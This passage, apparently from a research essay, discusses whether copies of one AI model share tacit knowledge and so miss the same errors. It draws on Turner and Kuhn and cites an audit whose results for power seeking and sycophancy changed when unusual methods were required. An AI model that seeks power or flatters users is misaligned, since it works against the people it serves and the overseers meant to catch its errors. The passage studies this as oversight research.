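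Turner doubted that the members of a group could all have the same tacit knowledge, because each person builds up their own habits. His doubt applies much less to five copies of one model. But Kuhn thought that science benefits when people judge differently, because the group then spreads its risks. In this study, agents that explored a wider range of methods did no better on the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues required unusual methods, a separate audit gave much better results for power seeking and worse ones for sycophancy. Copies may lose little by thinking alike when a benchmark exposes a bad idea within the hour. On a task with no such test, the other copies are likely to miss an error that one copy misses.
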